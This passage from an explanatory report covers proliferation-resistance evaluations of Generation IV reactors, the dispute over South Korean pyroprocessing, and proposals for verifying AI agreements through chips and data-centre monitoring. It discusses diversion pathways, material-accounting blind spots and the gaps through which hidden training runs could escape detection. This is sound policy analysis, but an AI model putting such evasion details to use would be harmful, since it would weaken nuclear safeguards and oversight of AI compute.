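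One unresolved question shows how much can turn on a single judgement. The IAEA checks irradiated plutonium every three months and unirradiated plutonium every month. Boyer was unsure how it would classify the ESFR's fresh fuel, which contains radioactive elements that may or may not make it hard to handle. Suppose three inspectors each spend one day at the site per visit. Running 90% of the time, the four reactors produce 1.26 gigawatt-years of electricity a year:

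| Visits per year | Inspector-days | Gigawatt-years per inspector-day | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 0.105 | High |
| 12 | 36 | 0.035 | Low |

A site with its own reprocessing plant would need far more inspection than this, but the rating can still drop two levels without any change to the plant. Boyer worried more that the IAEA might class the fuel as irradiated, inspect less often, and miss a diversion because the fuel was easier to handle than the agency had assumed.

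Analysts may also miss a pathway. Under the method, they should list every stream that contains nuclear material, including waste, much as safety engineers list hazards, and have outsiders review the result. This makes gaps less likely but cannot rule them out. The misuse subgroup also analysed only one of the six targets it had identified.

Summaries can also omit diversion pathways. *White Papers on Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection Characteristics* (Cheng, Cojazzi and colleagues, 2021) reports that the ESFR study found "no credible pathways" for concealed diversion, because safeguards would detect the removal of whole assemblies. That may be true of assemblies, but the study also rated the diversion of ingots and gave one route only a medium chance of detection. A reader who saw only the later summary would think the site much more resistant to diversion than the original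 ratings suggest.

Secrecy makes the evaluation harder to check. The IAEA keeps its assumptions about concealment confidential, weapons laboratories classify what they know about materials, and regulators protect their lists of sabotage targets. Public evaluations replace these details with broad categories. The working group accepts that conclusions drawn from these categories are approximate, and where they are too vague it recommends a protected study, which lets outsiders see the rating but not the reason for it.

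The choice of adversary can also change the outcome. Revision 6 suggests a military budget of about $2 billion a year for a country that has only reactors and $20 billion for one with a full fuel cycle. A secret project costing $300 million a year would take 15% of the smaller budget and 1.5% of the larger, so its cost rating would be low in the first country and very low in the second. Building the site may also change the country's capabilities, because its engineers would learn to reprocess fuel. The method therefore requires analysts to say whether they are judging the country before or after it builds the site.

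The working group considers its many assumptions partly an advantage. If a detection rating depends on a neutron detector at a certain door, the designers can require that detector. Turning assumptions into requirements in this way may be the method's best use in safeguards by design.

### The IAEA's checklist

The IAEA has its own method, from its International Project on Innovative Nuclear Reactors and Fuel Cycles (INPRO). The method starts from basic principles, derives user requirements from them, and sets criteria for each requirement. Each criterion consists of an indicator and an acceptance limit, and the assessor judges whether the system meets the criterion. INPRO covers economics, safety, waste and other subjects as well as proliferation resistance.

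Assessors can therefore use INPRO to judge whether a system is good enough and the forum's method to find where it is weakest. A government choosing a reactor would probably find INPRO's checklist easier to use, while a designer choosing between two layouts would learn more from the forum's analysis of pathways. Members of both projects have worked to make the two methods compatible.

### Did the evaluations change any reactor?

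The working group also studied the forum's six reactor types together with their designers, and published the results in the Generation IV International Forum's *Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection* (2011). They updated these papers between 2018 and 2023, according to Cipiti, in *Proliferation Resistance Insights for Fast Reactors*. Cheng and colleagues summarise the main findings:

| Reactor type | Updated paper | A finding that matters for safeguards |
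|---|---|---|
| Sodium-cooled fast | 2021 | Inspectors can count the assemblies, but sodium hides them from view |
| Lead-cooled fast | 2021 | In the smallest design, the whole core is one sealed unit |
| Gas-cooled fast | 2022 | Each assembly contains more than one significant quantity |
| Supercritical water | 2022 | Closest to today's reactors; even single rods can carry numbers |
| Very high temperature | 2022 | Inspectors can count fuel blocks but not identify single pebbles |
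| Molten salt | 2023 | In one design, plutonium-238 eventually exceeds half of the plutonium |

These papers, which the designers helped write, are less probing than the ESFR study and discuss each threat only qualitatively. The lead-cooled paper, for instance, calls it "virtually impossible" to modify the fuel plant beside one Russian reactor. That is a strong claim, because the state would own the plant and could spend years modifying it.

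Cheng and colleagues say the designs have gained protective features since 2011, but they do not attribute any particular change to the evaluations. The Canadian supercritical water reactor, for example, no longer refuels while running, which caused problems for inspectors at CANDU reactors, but its designers may have had other reasons for the change. The updated papers also contain suggestions that designers could still adopt, such as mixing other transuranics into the uranium blankets of some fast reactors to make the plutonium bred there less attractive to weapon makers.

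Timing probably limited the evaluation's effect. *The GIF Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection Methodology Applied to Gen IV* (2018) explains that the designs had so little detail in the first round that only a high-level evaluation was possible, but designers could still change them. By the second round, analysts had more detail and designers had less freedom to make changes, so the results were more useful for identifying which safeguards instruments still needed research.

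Revision 6 was still the current version of the method when Cheng and colleagues wrote in 2021. *Assessing a Proliferation Resistance Methodology* describes newer US work on a separate method that concentrates on intrinsic features, with a sodium-cooled fast reactor among its case studies. Such a method could avoid the detection ratings that the forum's experts found so difficult, but it would be less useful for judging whether inspectors could make up for a weakness in the design.

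## South Korea's pyroprocessing and the claim of proliferation resistance

South Korea wants to recycle its spent fuel by pyroprocessing, the method assumed in the forum's fast reactor study. Its researchers argue that this method resists proliferation because it never yields pure plutonium. South Korea needs American consent to reprocess fuel of American origin, which the United States has still not given after a ten-year joint study.

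### From spent fuel to a mixed ingot

Rokkasho uses PUREX, an aqueous process that weapons programmes have also used. The plant separates the plutonium from the uranium, and only then blends some of the material back together as MOX powder.

A pyroprocessing plant chops up the fuel and turns the uranium oxide into metal. The metal goes into a bath of molten salt, where an electric current draws off most of the uranium. A later step collects the plutonium together with the other transuranics (neptunium, americium and curium), some uranium, and some rare earths, which are fission products that behave similarly. Most of the other fission products end up in the waste. The product is a metal ingot meant as fuel for a fast reactor.

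The amount of uranium in the ingot is a design choice. *Proliferation Resistance Assessment of Pyroprocessing* (Kwon, Ko and Kim, 2012) describes a calculation by the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) that assumed a 15 kg ingot with 64% transuranics, 20% uranium and 16% rare earths. *Nuclear fuel reprocessing* (Woo, Chirayath and Fuhrmann, 2020) considers a mixture of equal parts uranium and transuranics. Plutonium makes up about 82% of the transuranics in typical spent fuel, so KAERI's ingot would contain about 8 kg of plutonium, or one significant quantity. A state would need about 19 kg of the more dilute mixture for the same amount of plutonium.

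### Crowded pools and a neighbour's privilege

South Korea had accumulated more than 17,500 tonnes of spent fuel by 2021, according to the business news site KED Global. In 2010, Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who opposes reprocessing, gave three reasons for the country's interest in it: local governments resisted longer storage at the power stations, the United States had allowed Japan to reprocess but not South Korea, and North Korea's weapons programme had caused alarm (von Hippel, in *South Korean Reprocessing*).

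The government also expected to produce much more spent fuel. *Why South Korea needs pyroprocessing* (Park, 2009) reports that it planned to add about 18 reactors to the existing 20 by 2030. Supporters of pyroprocessing wanted fast reactors to consume the transuranics, which would leave less long-lived waste to bury.

Crowded spent fuel pools are a weak argument for pyroprocessing. A plant that treated 400 tonnes a year, half of Rokkasho's capacity, would need 44 years to process 17,500 tonnes of spent fuel, and the reactors would keep discharging more. Moving old fuel into dry casks would free space much sooner. South Korea also has no fast reactor that could use the resulting ingots, so it would have to store them as well.

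South Korea has a stronger political argument in asking for equal treatment with Japan. When von Hippel wrote, Japan was the only state without nuclear weapons that reprocessed or tried to. But Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant needed its own inspection system, which shows how much work the IAEA would face in South Korea.

### What the mixture does to stop a state

Supporters claim that plutonium from pyroprocessing stays in a mixture with other elements that is too radioactive, hot and impure to use directly in a weapon. Aju News, a South Korean outlet, describes the product as "thermally and radioactively far too hot".

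The plutonium does stay mixed in normal operation, but how much this helps depends on how easily someone could purify it. *Proliferation Risk Reduction Study of Alternative Spent Fuel Processing* (Bari, Cheng and colleagues, 2009) examined this by using the Generation IV forum's method to compare pyroprocessing and two newer aqueous processes with PUREX. Robert Bari of Brookhaven led the team of experts from six US national laboratories.

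Pyroprocessing ranked in the best group, but the experts found "only a modest improvement" over PUREX, and mainly against non-state groups. A state able to build and run such a plant could also purify the product, either there or at a secret plant. If it had prepared well and then openly abandoned its commitments, it could convert the plant in a few days to a few weeks to produce pure plutonium. Bari and colleagues note that the IAEA or the UN Security Council could easily take that long to agree on a response.

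In KAERI's reply, Kwon and colleagues concede that most intrinsic barriers are ineffective against states, and that improving the process a country has chosen matters more than arguing over which process resists proliferation best. They recommend safeguards by design to make that improvement. But they maintain that the barriers can work against thieves and a state acting in secret, and that pyroprocessing is much better than the alternatives in both cases.

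Both papers draw on the same draft assessment by the US government, so they disagree mostly about how to read it. The American experts found that pyroprocessing offered little extra resistance to secret diversion by a capable state, but they thought inspectors might readily detect an attempt to separate pure plutonium inside the plant. This partly supports KAERI's claim, because a state acting in secret would need an extra step that somebody could notice. But inspectors would have to know what was happening inside the plant, which would be harder than at Rokkasho.

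### Half a millisievert an hour

The claim that the product is too radioactive can be checked against the threshold for self-protecting material, which is at least 1 sievert an hour at one metre. That is enough to make a person ill within about an hour. IAEA guidance allows lighter physical protection for such material.

Kang and von Hippel (2005), in *Limited Proliferation-Resistance Benefits from Recycling Unseparated Transuranics and Lanthanides*, calculated the dose from 1 kg of metal, using light water reactor fuel that had cooled for 20 years:

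| 1 kg of metal | Dose at one metre |
|---|---|
| Weapons-grade plutonium | 0.001 mSv per hour |
| Reactor-grade plutonium | 0.009 mSv per hour |
| All transuranics, without rare earths | 0.5 mSv per hour |
| Self-protection threshold | 1,000 mSv per hour |

The mixture gives off about 60 times as much radiation as its plutonium alone, but only a two-thousandth of the threshold. Someone would have to stand beside it for about 2,000 hours to receive 1 sievert. An amount containing 8 kg of plutonium would give off roughly ten times as much, which is still far below the threshold.

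The mixture also produces about twice as much heat as reactor-grade plutonium. Kang and von Hippel think a weapon-maker who could handle reactor-grade plutonium could handle the mixture too.

A strong radiation barrier would have to come from the rare earths, and only two of their isotopes would contribute much to it. Cerium-144 is intensely radioactive but has a half-life of less than ten months. If all of it stayed with the transuranics, the dose rate from 1 kg of the metal would start at about 8 sieverts an hour but fall below the threshold in a little over two years. Europium-154 lasts much longer, but Edwin Lyman pointed out to Kang and von Hippel that europium does not stay with the transuranics in the American version of pyroprocessing.

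KAERI reached a different result. Kwon and colleagues calculated that the ingot with 16% rare earths, made from ten-year-old fuel, would meet the threshold, but that an ingot with 4% would not.

Their paper does not say which isotopes are responsible, but Kang and von Hippel's figures make it possible to estimate. KAERI's low figure corresponds to keeping 5% of the fuel's rare earths and its high figure to about 21%. If the ingot kept the same share of the europium, the doses after ten years would be:

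| What stays in the 15 kg ingot | Estimated dose at one metre |
|---|---|
| All the cerium-144, no europium | 0.01 Sv per hour |
| 5% of the europium-154 | 0.6 Sv per hour |
| 21% of the europium-154 | 2 Sv per hour |

(The ingot would absorb some of its own radiation, so the true values would be lower.)

Like KAERI's results, these estimates put one ingot above the threshold and one below, so KAERI probably assumed that europium stays with the other rare earths. If Lyman's point also applies to the Korean process, both ingots would be far below the threshold. Operators also have a reason to remove more of the rare earths, because they are undesirable in reactor fuel.

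The radiation barrier would be stronger in a future system that recycled its fuel quickly. A paper from Argonne National Laboratory calculated a dose rate of 4 sieverts an hour from 10 kg of product, assuming that a fast reactor's fuel would go through the plant 100 days after leaving the core. Much of South Korea's spent fuel is decades old, so its radioactive cerium has long since decayed.

Kwon and colleagues also argue that the threshold is very strict and that the products of most reprocessing plants fail it. That is fair, but it does not support the claim that this product is special. They add that spent fuel loses its protection over time, so a repository could become a "plutonium mine". This is a drawback of burying fuel, but digging canisters out of deep rock would be a large and visible project, while an ingot in a store is already out of the ground and concentrated.

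The choice of process changes little for guards. Bari and colleagues put the products of all the processes they studied in the highest security category, and doubted that the radiation would deter a thief who was willing to be injured. The main advantage they found was that a thief would have to do more work to get pure plutonium.

### No well-mixed tank at the start

A pyroprocessing plant starts with solid pieces of fuel. The amount of plutonium varies from rod to rod and along each rod, so a sample from one piece is a poor guide to the rest. The plant has no equivalent of Rokkasho's tank of dissolved fuel, where the liquid is well mixed and a small sample represents the whole.

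The material remains uneven in later steps, because salt and metal may not mix completely and some sticks to the equipment. Plutonium from several batches of fuel also builds up in the salt before operators remove it, so an inspector cannot match an ingot to the fuel it came from. In one American concept, about 30 kg of plutonium, almost four significant quantities, would have remained inside the equipment, where nobody could measure it directly.

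Inspectors could instead count neutrons. Curium-244 makes up less than 0.4% of the transuranics in the fuel that Kang and von Hippel analysed, but emits about 99% of the neutrons. A neutron count therefore measures curium fairly directly, but almost none of the signal comes from plutonium. To estimate the plutonium, inspectors would multiply the mass of curium by the ratio of plutonium to curium, which is about 220 to 1 in that fuel. If a detector indicated 10 grams of curium-244, they would infer 2.2 kg of plutonium.

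This works only as long as the plutonium and curium stay together. If someone removed plutonium and left the curium behind, the neutron count would barely change. The ratio of plutonium to curium also differs between fuel assemblies, because it depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor and how long it has cooled. Inspectors would have to get the ratio from chemical analysis of samples or from a computer model based on the operator's records, which the operator could falsify.

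Direct measurements of spent fuel and mixed metal without dissolving them had errors of 5–10% when American laboratories reviewed the methods in the 2000s, no better than the operator's computer estimates. The laboratories wanted to get below 1%. The difference matters more as a plant gets bigger. The table assumes 8 kg of plutonium per tonne of spent fuel, as at Rokkasho, and an error that shifts all the year's measurements in the same direction:

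| Spent fuel per year | Plutonium per year | Detectable loss, 1% error | Detectable loss, 5% error | Detectable loss, 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 t | 80 kg | 2.6 kg | 13 kg | 26 kg |
| 100 t | 800 kg | 26 kg | 132 kg | 263 kg |
| 400 t | 3,200 kg | 105 kg | 526 kg | 1,053 kg |

With a 1% error, the accounts of a small pilot plant could reveal the loss of a single significant quantity. But a plant large enough to reduce South Korea's stock could, with a 5% error, lose 65 significant quantities a year before the annual balance reliably showed it.

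Designers could deal with part of the problem by adding a step that melts and mixes the incoming fuel, so that a sample would represent the whole batch. Of the options American researchers considered, this would give the most accurate material accounts but also disrupt the process the most. Designers would have to decide whether to include it before the plant's design was final, because every later step depends on the form in which the fuel arrives.

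Otherwise, inspectors would have to rely on cameras, neutron detectors at every opening and close monitoring of the process, as they do at Rokkasho. Kwon and colleagues note that the material's radiation would make containment and surveillance easier, because operators would have to handle it remotely in shielded cells. But an ingot contains a whole significant quantity, so surveillance would have to detect the removal of even one.

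### Tests without plutonium

KAERI's PRIDE test facility runs the main steps of the process on an engineering scale, using depleted uranium and non-radioactive substitutes for fission products. These tests can show that the machines work together and that workers can operate them remotely, but not how well inspectors could account for plutonium using neutron counts, because the material contains no plutonium or curium. The joint study's tests with real spent fuel took place in the United States.

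In September 2021, South Korea's science ministry denied that pyroprocessing had reached the stage of demonstration and commercial use, according to Kim's *Official Approval of Korea-US Joint Research Report*. The error estimates for an industrial plant are therefore still largely projections, as are the claims that better instruments would reduce the errors.

### A history that makes Washington cautious

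South Korea ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s and tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States put pressure on both countries, and the sale fell through. South Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975. In a 1992 agreement with North Korea, it also promised not to reprocess (SAIS U.S.-Korea Yearbook, 2011). North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

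In 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium in the early 1980s and enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium with lasers in 2000. The plutonium was less than a ten-thousandth of a significant quantity, and the IAEA found no sign that the work had continued. The experiments mattered because KAERI, the institute that now promotes pyroprocessing, had carried them out without telling inspectors.

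After India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium separated with American help, the Ford and Carter administrations opposed exports of reprocessing technology. But in 2001 the Bush administration recommended research on pyroprocessing in its energy policy, partly because it expected the method to resist proliferation better.

By 2011 the Obama administration had taken a firmer line. An American official said that "pyroprocessing is reprocessing", a clearer statement than either administration had made before, according to the Arms Control Association (2011). The label mattered because the two countries' nuclear cooperation agreement restricted reprocessing. If pyroprocessing had counted as something else, such as a way to prepare waste, South Korea could have argued that it needed no special permission.

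### Ten years of joint research

The two governments agreed at the end of 2010 to conduct a Joint Fuel Cycle Study to assess whether pyroprocessing was technically feasible, economic and acceptable on non-proliferation grounds. They also worked with the IAEA on possible safeguards.

While the joint study was under way, the United States and South Korea negotiated a new cooperation agreement, which took effect in 2015. South Korea wanted advance consent to enrich uranium and reprocess American-origin fuel but did not get it (Kim 2026, *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case*). The agreement created a high-level commission to discuss such matters, so the joint study could still lead to consent later.

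The study's steering committee approved the ten-year report in 2021. According to *Why joint US-South Korean research on plutonium separation raises nuclear proliferation danger* (von Hippel and Kang, 2022), the committee made no policy recommendation on pyroprocessing and decided to continue the research. A senior American official told von Hippel and Kang that the governments would need at least three or four more years to reach conclusions about feasibility and proliferation. Aju News described the result more positively, reporting that the study recommended further research towards commercial use.

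Outsiders cannot judge the report because the South Korean government approved it without disclosing the results, according to Asia Economy's *10 Years of Research and Reexamination?*. The government also set up a committee to decide whether domestic research should continue. The same laboratories have published some technical work, such as *Waste Stream Treatment and Waste Form Fabrication for Pyroprocessing* (Frank, Ebert and colleagues, 2015), which describes ways to treat the waste, but waste forms were never the main dispute. The published literature has no agreed estimate, from the study, of how well inspectors could detect a diversion.

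Before the study ended, von Hippel told the Pulitzer Center that it had become a "playpen" dominated by scientists who favoured the technology. He has long opposed reprocessing, so his view is not neutral either. The governments could answer him most simply by publishing the measurement results and the assumptions about diversion, although they would have to withhold details that could help someone evade inspectors.

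### Consent in principle, talks in difficulty

President Trump and President Lee Jae Myung changed the political position at a summit in October 2025. In the fact sheet that followed, the United States said it "supports the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. The text, quoted in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors* (2025), makes this support subject to American law and the existing cooperation agreement, and does not give consent to build a plant.

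South Korea's national security adviser, Wi Sung-lac, said that the purpose was purely economic and had nothing to do with the potential to build weapons (Financial News' *Wi Sung-lac* (2025)). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing* warns that the same capabilities could produce material for weapons, at a time when South Koreans are openly debating whether to have their own. Wi may be describing his government's intentions correctly, but a reprocessing plant would outlast that government by decades, and a later one might have different intentions.

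South Korea and the United States opened formal talks in Seoul on 2 and 3 June 2026. They could revise the whole cooperation agreement, amend part of it or issue new rules under it, according to *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* (Park, 2026). The negotiators also had to deal with South Korea's plan for nuclear-powered submarines, which probably needs a separate legal arrangement for the fuel. The working groups covered safeguards, among other subjects, according to IPUS's *ROK US Policy Brief* (2026).

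By September, pyroprocessing had become part of a dispute over South Korean investment in the United States. The two governments disagreed about which reactor design to build and whether South Korea would join a pyroprocessing project, which the American side wanted to link to the investment (김 (2026), in *272조 대미 투자, 막판에 발목 잡은 '원전'...한미 협상 왜 늦어지나*). In late October, an American official said that enrichment and reprocessing still needed further discussion, according to Park (2026), in *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*.

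In July the United States had signed a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia that could allow enrichment there after a two-year study. South Koreans followed this closely, since an ally that already runs a large nuclear industry could reasonably ask for terms at least as good. American negotiators may find it hard to refuse such a request on principle, so the conditions they attach matter more.

One useful condition would be to involve the IAEA before KAERI chooses a plant's layout, and to require a design that lets inspectors measure the plutonium in the incoming fuel. South Korea would have to accept a more complicated process and probably a higher cost. It would also have to show, using real spent fuel at the plant's planned scale, that material accounting can detect a loss.

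## AI chips and data centres: could they be designed for inspection?

Several researchers have proposed verifying agreements to limit AI through the hardware, with the IAEA as a partial model. A computation leaves nothing to measure unless someone has arranged for it to, so inspectors would face a different problem from the one at a pyroprocessing plant, where the plutonium is hard to measure.

An AI model consists mostly of billions of numbers called weights. Developers set them by training, in which thousands of specialised chips (GPUs or accelerators) work on one calculation for weeks or months. That much hardware is hard to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading system of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts, about the output of the largest small modular reactors.

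### What inspectors would need to know

An agreement might restrict who has AI chips, how much computing they do with them, or which models they train. Inspectors would have to find out where the chips are, how much computation runs on them, and whether that computation is part of a large training run.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work much as safeguards inspectors would, by separating declared activities from undeclared ones:

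| Task | In AI | Nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Check what the developer declared | Confirm that it trained and tested its models as it described | Confirm that declared material is present |
| Look for undeclared work at known sites | Account for all the computing at each data centre | Look for diversion and misuse |
| Look for undeclared sites | Search for hidden data centres or large scattered groups of chips | Search for plants such as those Iraq hid before 1991 |

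They consider only uses of thousands of chips over several months, so that verification would not intrude on smaller projects. One possible rule is that before releasing a new model widely, a developer must test how much it would help someone acquire weapons of mass destruction. To verify compliance, inspectors would need to know that the developer released the same model it tested.

### Shavit's proposal of 2023

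Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out one of the first detailed schemes. (Chinchilla is a language model.) Shavit, then at Harvard, assumed an adversary that would break the rules only if it could still appear to comply. A state that secretly diverts plutonium behaves in the same way, while one that breaks out does not. The scheme works as follows:

1. From time to time, each chip's firmware, its built-in basic software, saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. Inspectors receive only a hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can reconstruct the weights.
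2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and ask the developer for the transcript that matches each snapshot. The two sides then check, by repeating parts of the training securely, that the transcript really leads to those weights.
4. Countries that make chips keep track of every one, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

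Random sampling works better in a data centre than in a spent fuel pool, because large training runs use so many chips. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, and a forbidden run used 1,000 of them. By the IAEA's sampling formula, inspectors who checked 230 chips would have a 90% chance of picking at least one that was used in the run. If the run used 10,000 chips, they would need to check only 23. In the pool of 600 fuel assemblies, where two could hold enough plutonium for a weapon, inspectors needed to check 411 assemblies for the same chance of picking at least one of the two.

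An inspected chip can reveal the forbidden run only if it saved a snapshot during that run. If only half of the 1,000 chips did, inspectors would have to double the sample to about 460, which is still manageable.

The sample also has to come from a complete list of chips, which is difficult to keep even though chip manufacturing is concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC made more than 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Yet the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies.

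Shavit described the scheme as a high-level design with open problems. One problem is that hundreds of thousands of chips had already gone on sale by 2023, and many lacked the security features the scheme needs. Governments might be unable to upgrade or even find them. Because of those chips, inspectors could not be confident of detecting training runs below a certain size.

### Where is the chip?

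Location is the simplest thing to check. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so a reply that takes one millisecond must come from within 100 km. Someone could make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but not closer, because physics limits how fast the signal can travel. The key must stay inside the chip, or another machine could answer for it.

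Routers and computers add their own delays, which make the result less precise. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not always from Singapore, and not enough to identify a building.

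Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, introduced a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. The software estimates where chips are from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips, outside the United States. The tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time, half as many as Colossus alone had in early 2025. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News.

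Knowing where a chip is resembles knowing which pool holds a fuel assembly, except that the assembly sits idle, while a chip in an approved building could be training a forbidden model. Nvidia also checks in person that products are still at customers' sites, which confirms their location more precisely but doesn't show how they are used.

### What is it running?

Some chips can already send signed reports about their software. Secure boot lets a chip start only if its basic software is an approved version. Confidential computing keeps a customer's data and code in a protected area and lets the chip prove which software it started with. Baker and colleagues note that some versions of these features are common because customers want them for their own security.

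An inspector would need to know much more than whether a chip started with the right firmware. A firmware report is like a seal on a reactor building, which shows that nobody forced the door but not what the operator did inside. To verify a training run, inspectors would have to identify the program, the data and the model, even if the developer had disguised them. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

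Inspectors would also have to trust the chip itself, and the company or country that supplied it might have hidden something in it. The counterpart of design information verification would be to scan the chip's microscopic circuits and compare them with the design files. Baker and colleagues list this as unsolved too.

### Could it refuse to run?

A third kind of feature would limit what a chip can do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a security system for AI chips that governments could adapt to different agreements. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work. The companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), describes a "guarantee processor" that would check the chip's computations against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure to protect it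 from tampering. Manufacturers could build the system into new chips or add it to existing ones. Another option is to adapt the network interface, which connects a chip to the others, because large training runs need it.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect.

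Nuclear safeguards have no real counterpart to a usage limit built into a chip. The IAEA can detect a violation but cannot switch off a reactor. A built-in limit would prevent the violation, but it would also give whoever controlled it power over everyone who depended on the chip. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of that power.

The three kinds of feature are at very different stages:

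| Feature | What it could establish | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | In use on more than 100,000 GPUs |
| Secure boot, confidential computing | Which basic software started | On sale, for customers' security |
| Proof-of-learning | That a recorded training run produced certain weights | Research prototypes since 2021 |
| Signed record of a whole workload | What a chip has been computing | Proposal with unsolved problems |
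| Guarantee processor | That a chip stays within agreed limits | Proposal |

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the American bill that has come closest to passing, deals only with where chips are. According to CSIS, the version Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 required advanced AI chips to have security mechanisms, such as periodic location checks, before export. It also required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

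The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the chip security bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)). By July, the bill's supporters expected to attach it to the Senate's annual defence bill, according to a news report republished by Senator Jim Banks (Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026)).

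The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding it to the defence bill, along with other restrictions on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The act was not yet law on 4 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

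Newsroom America describes three methods in the draft: facility inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips. The choice matters because a company's statement is like a nuclear operator's ledger, which inspectors would not accept without their own measurements. A signed and timed reply from a chip is much harder to fake.

### Objections from Nvidia and China

Nvidia has argued against building controls into chips. In an August 2025 blog post, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's GPUs should have no back doors or kill switches, because hackers would find any permanent flaw. He distinguished such features from software that customers choose to install to monitor their own equipment.

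The objection is strong for remote shutdown but weaker for location reporting. Attackers who took over a shutdown feature could stop every service that ran on the chips, perhaps including those used by hospitals and banks, while attackers who took over a reporting feature might learn where chips are or fake their location. Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers also suggests that the company no longer treats all tracking as unacceptable.

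Nvidia's views on feasibility are harder to establish. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which it is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. Newsroom America, which relays the interview from MIT Technology Review, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in the outcome, but the existence of Fleet Intelligence supports at least part of his account.

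On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors.

The regulator had an obvious interest in promoting Chinese chips, but its concern had some basis. The act is meant to help the United States keep chips away from China, and Foster's planned licences would let an American authority decide which chips may run. This is export control, in which the seller's government monitors the buyer, whereas IAEA safeguards rest on the inspected state's own agreement with an international agency.

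A treaty between the United States and China would therefore need equipment that both could trust. Authentication, which caused so much trouble at Rokkasho, would not be enough, because the inspected state would also worry about what the inspectors' devices might leak or switch off. Baker and colleagues suggest letting both sides examine the devices in advance and making the designs for the security parts of chips open-source.

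### Measures in the building

Some of the difficulty with chips can be avoided by watching them from outside. Each measure for a data centre has a rough nuclear counterpart, though the missing pieces differ:

| Measure | Nuclear counterpart | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Power meters | Material balance | A reliable estimate of the power that declared work should need |
| Network taps | Monitoring liquids at Rokkasho | A way to recognise a workload from the data between chips |
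| Traceable cables | Tracing pipes before the cells close | Protection against later rewiring |
| Sealed racks | Seal on a reactor core | Tamper-proof enclosures that allow repairs |
| Rerunning sampled work | Laboratory analysis of samples | Trusted computers and tests for faked records |
| Limited links to the outside | Barriers that delay thieves | Limits that customers and operators can live with |

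Meters and sensors have one advantage over new chips, which is that technicians could add some of them to existing data centres.

### Balancing the power bill

A power balance works much like a balance of nuclear material. Inspectors estimate how much electricity the declared work should need and compare that with how much the site used. If the site used more than estimated, the chips may also have done undeclared work.

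At Colossus, 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips comes to 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. If inspectors could estimate the expected power with a standard deviation of 1%, as in a reprocessing plant's plutonium balance, that standard deviation would be 3 megawatts, or the power for 2,000 chips. By the same rule of 3.29 standard deviations, they could reliably detect undeclared work only if it used at least about 6,600 chips.

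A training run on 6,600 chips could carry out about 2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, if each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and the run achieves 40% of that. The power balance alone could therefore miss a run twice the size of the 10^25 threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

The real uncertainty could be greater, because a developer could understate how efficiently its declared program runs and hide other work in the difference. Baker and colleagues therefore want inspectors to calculate the best efficiency the program could achieve on the site's hardware. They list this too as an unsolved problem, since the answer varies with the program and the equipment.

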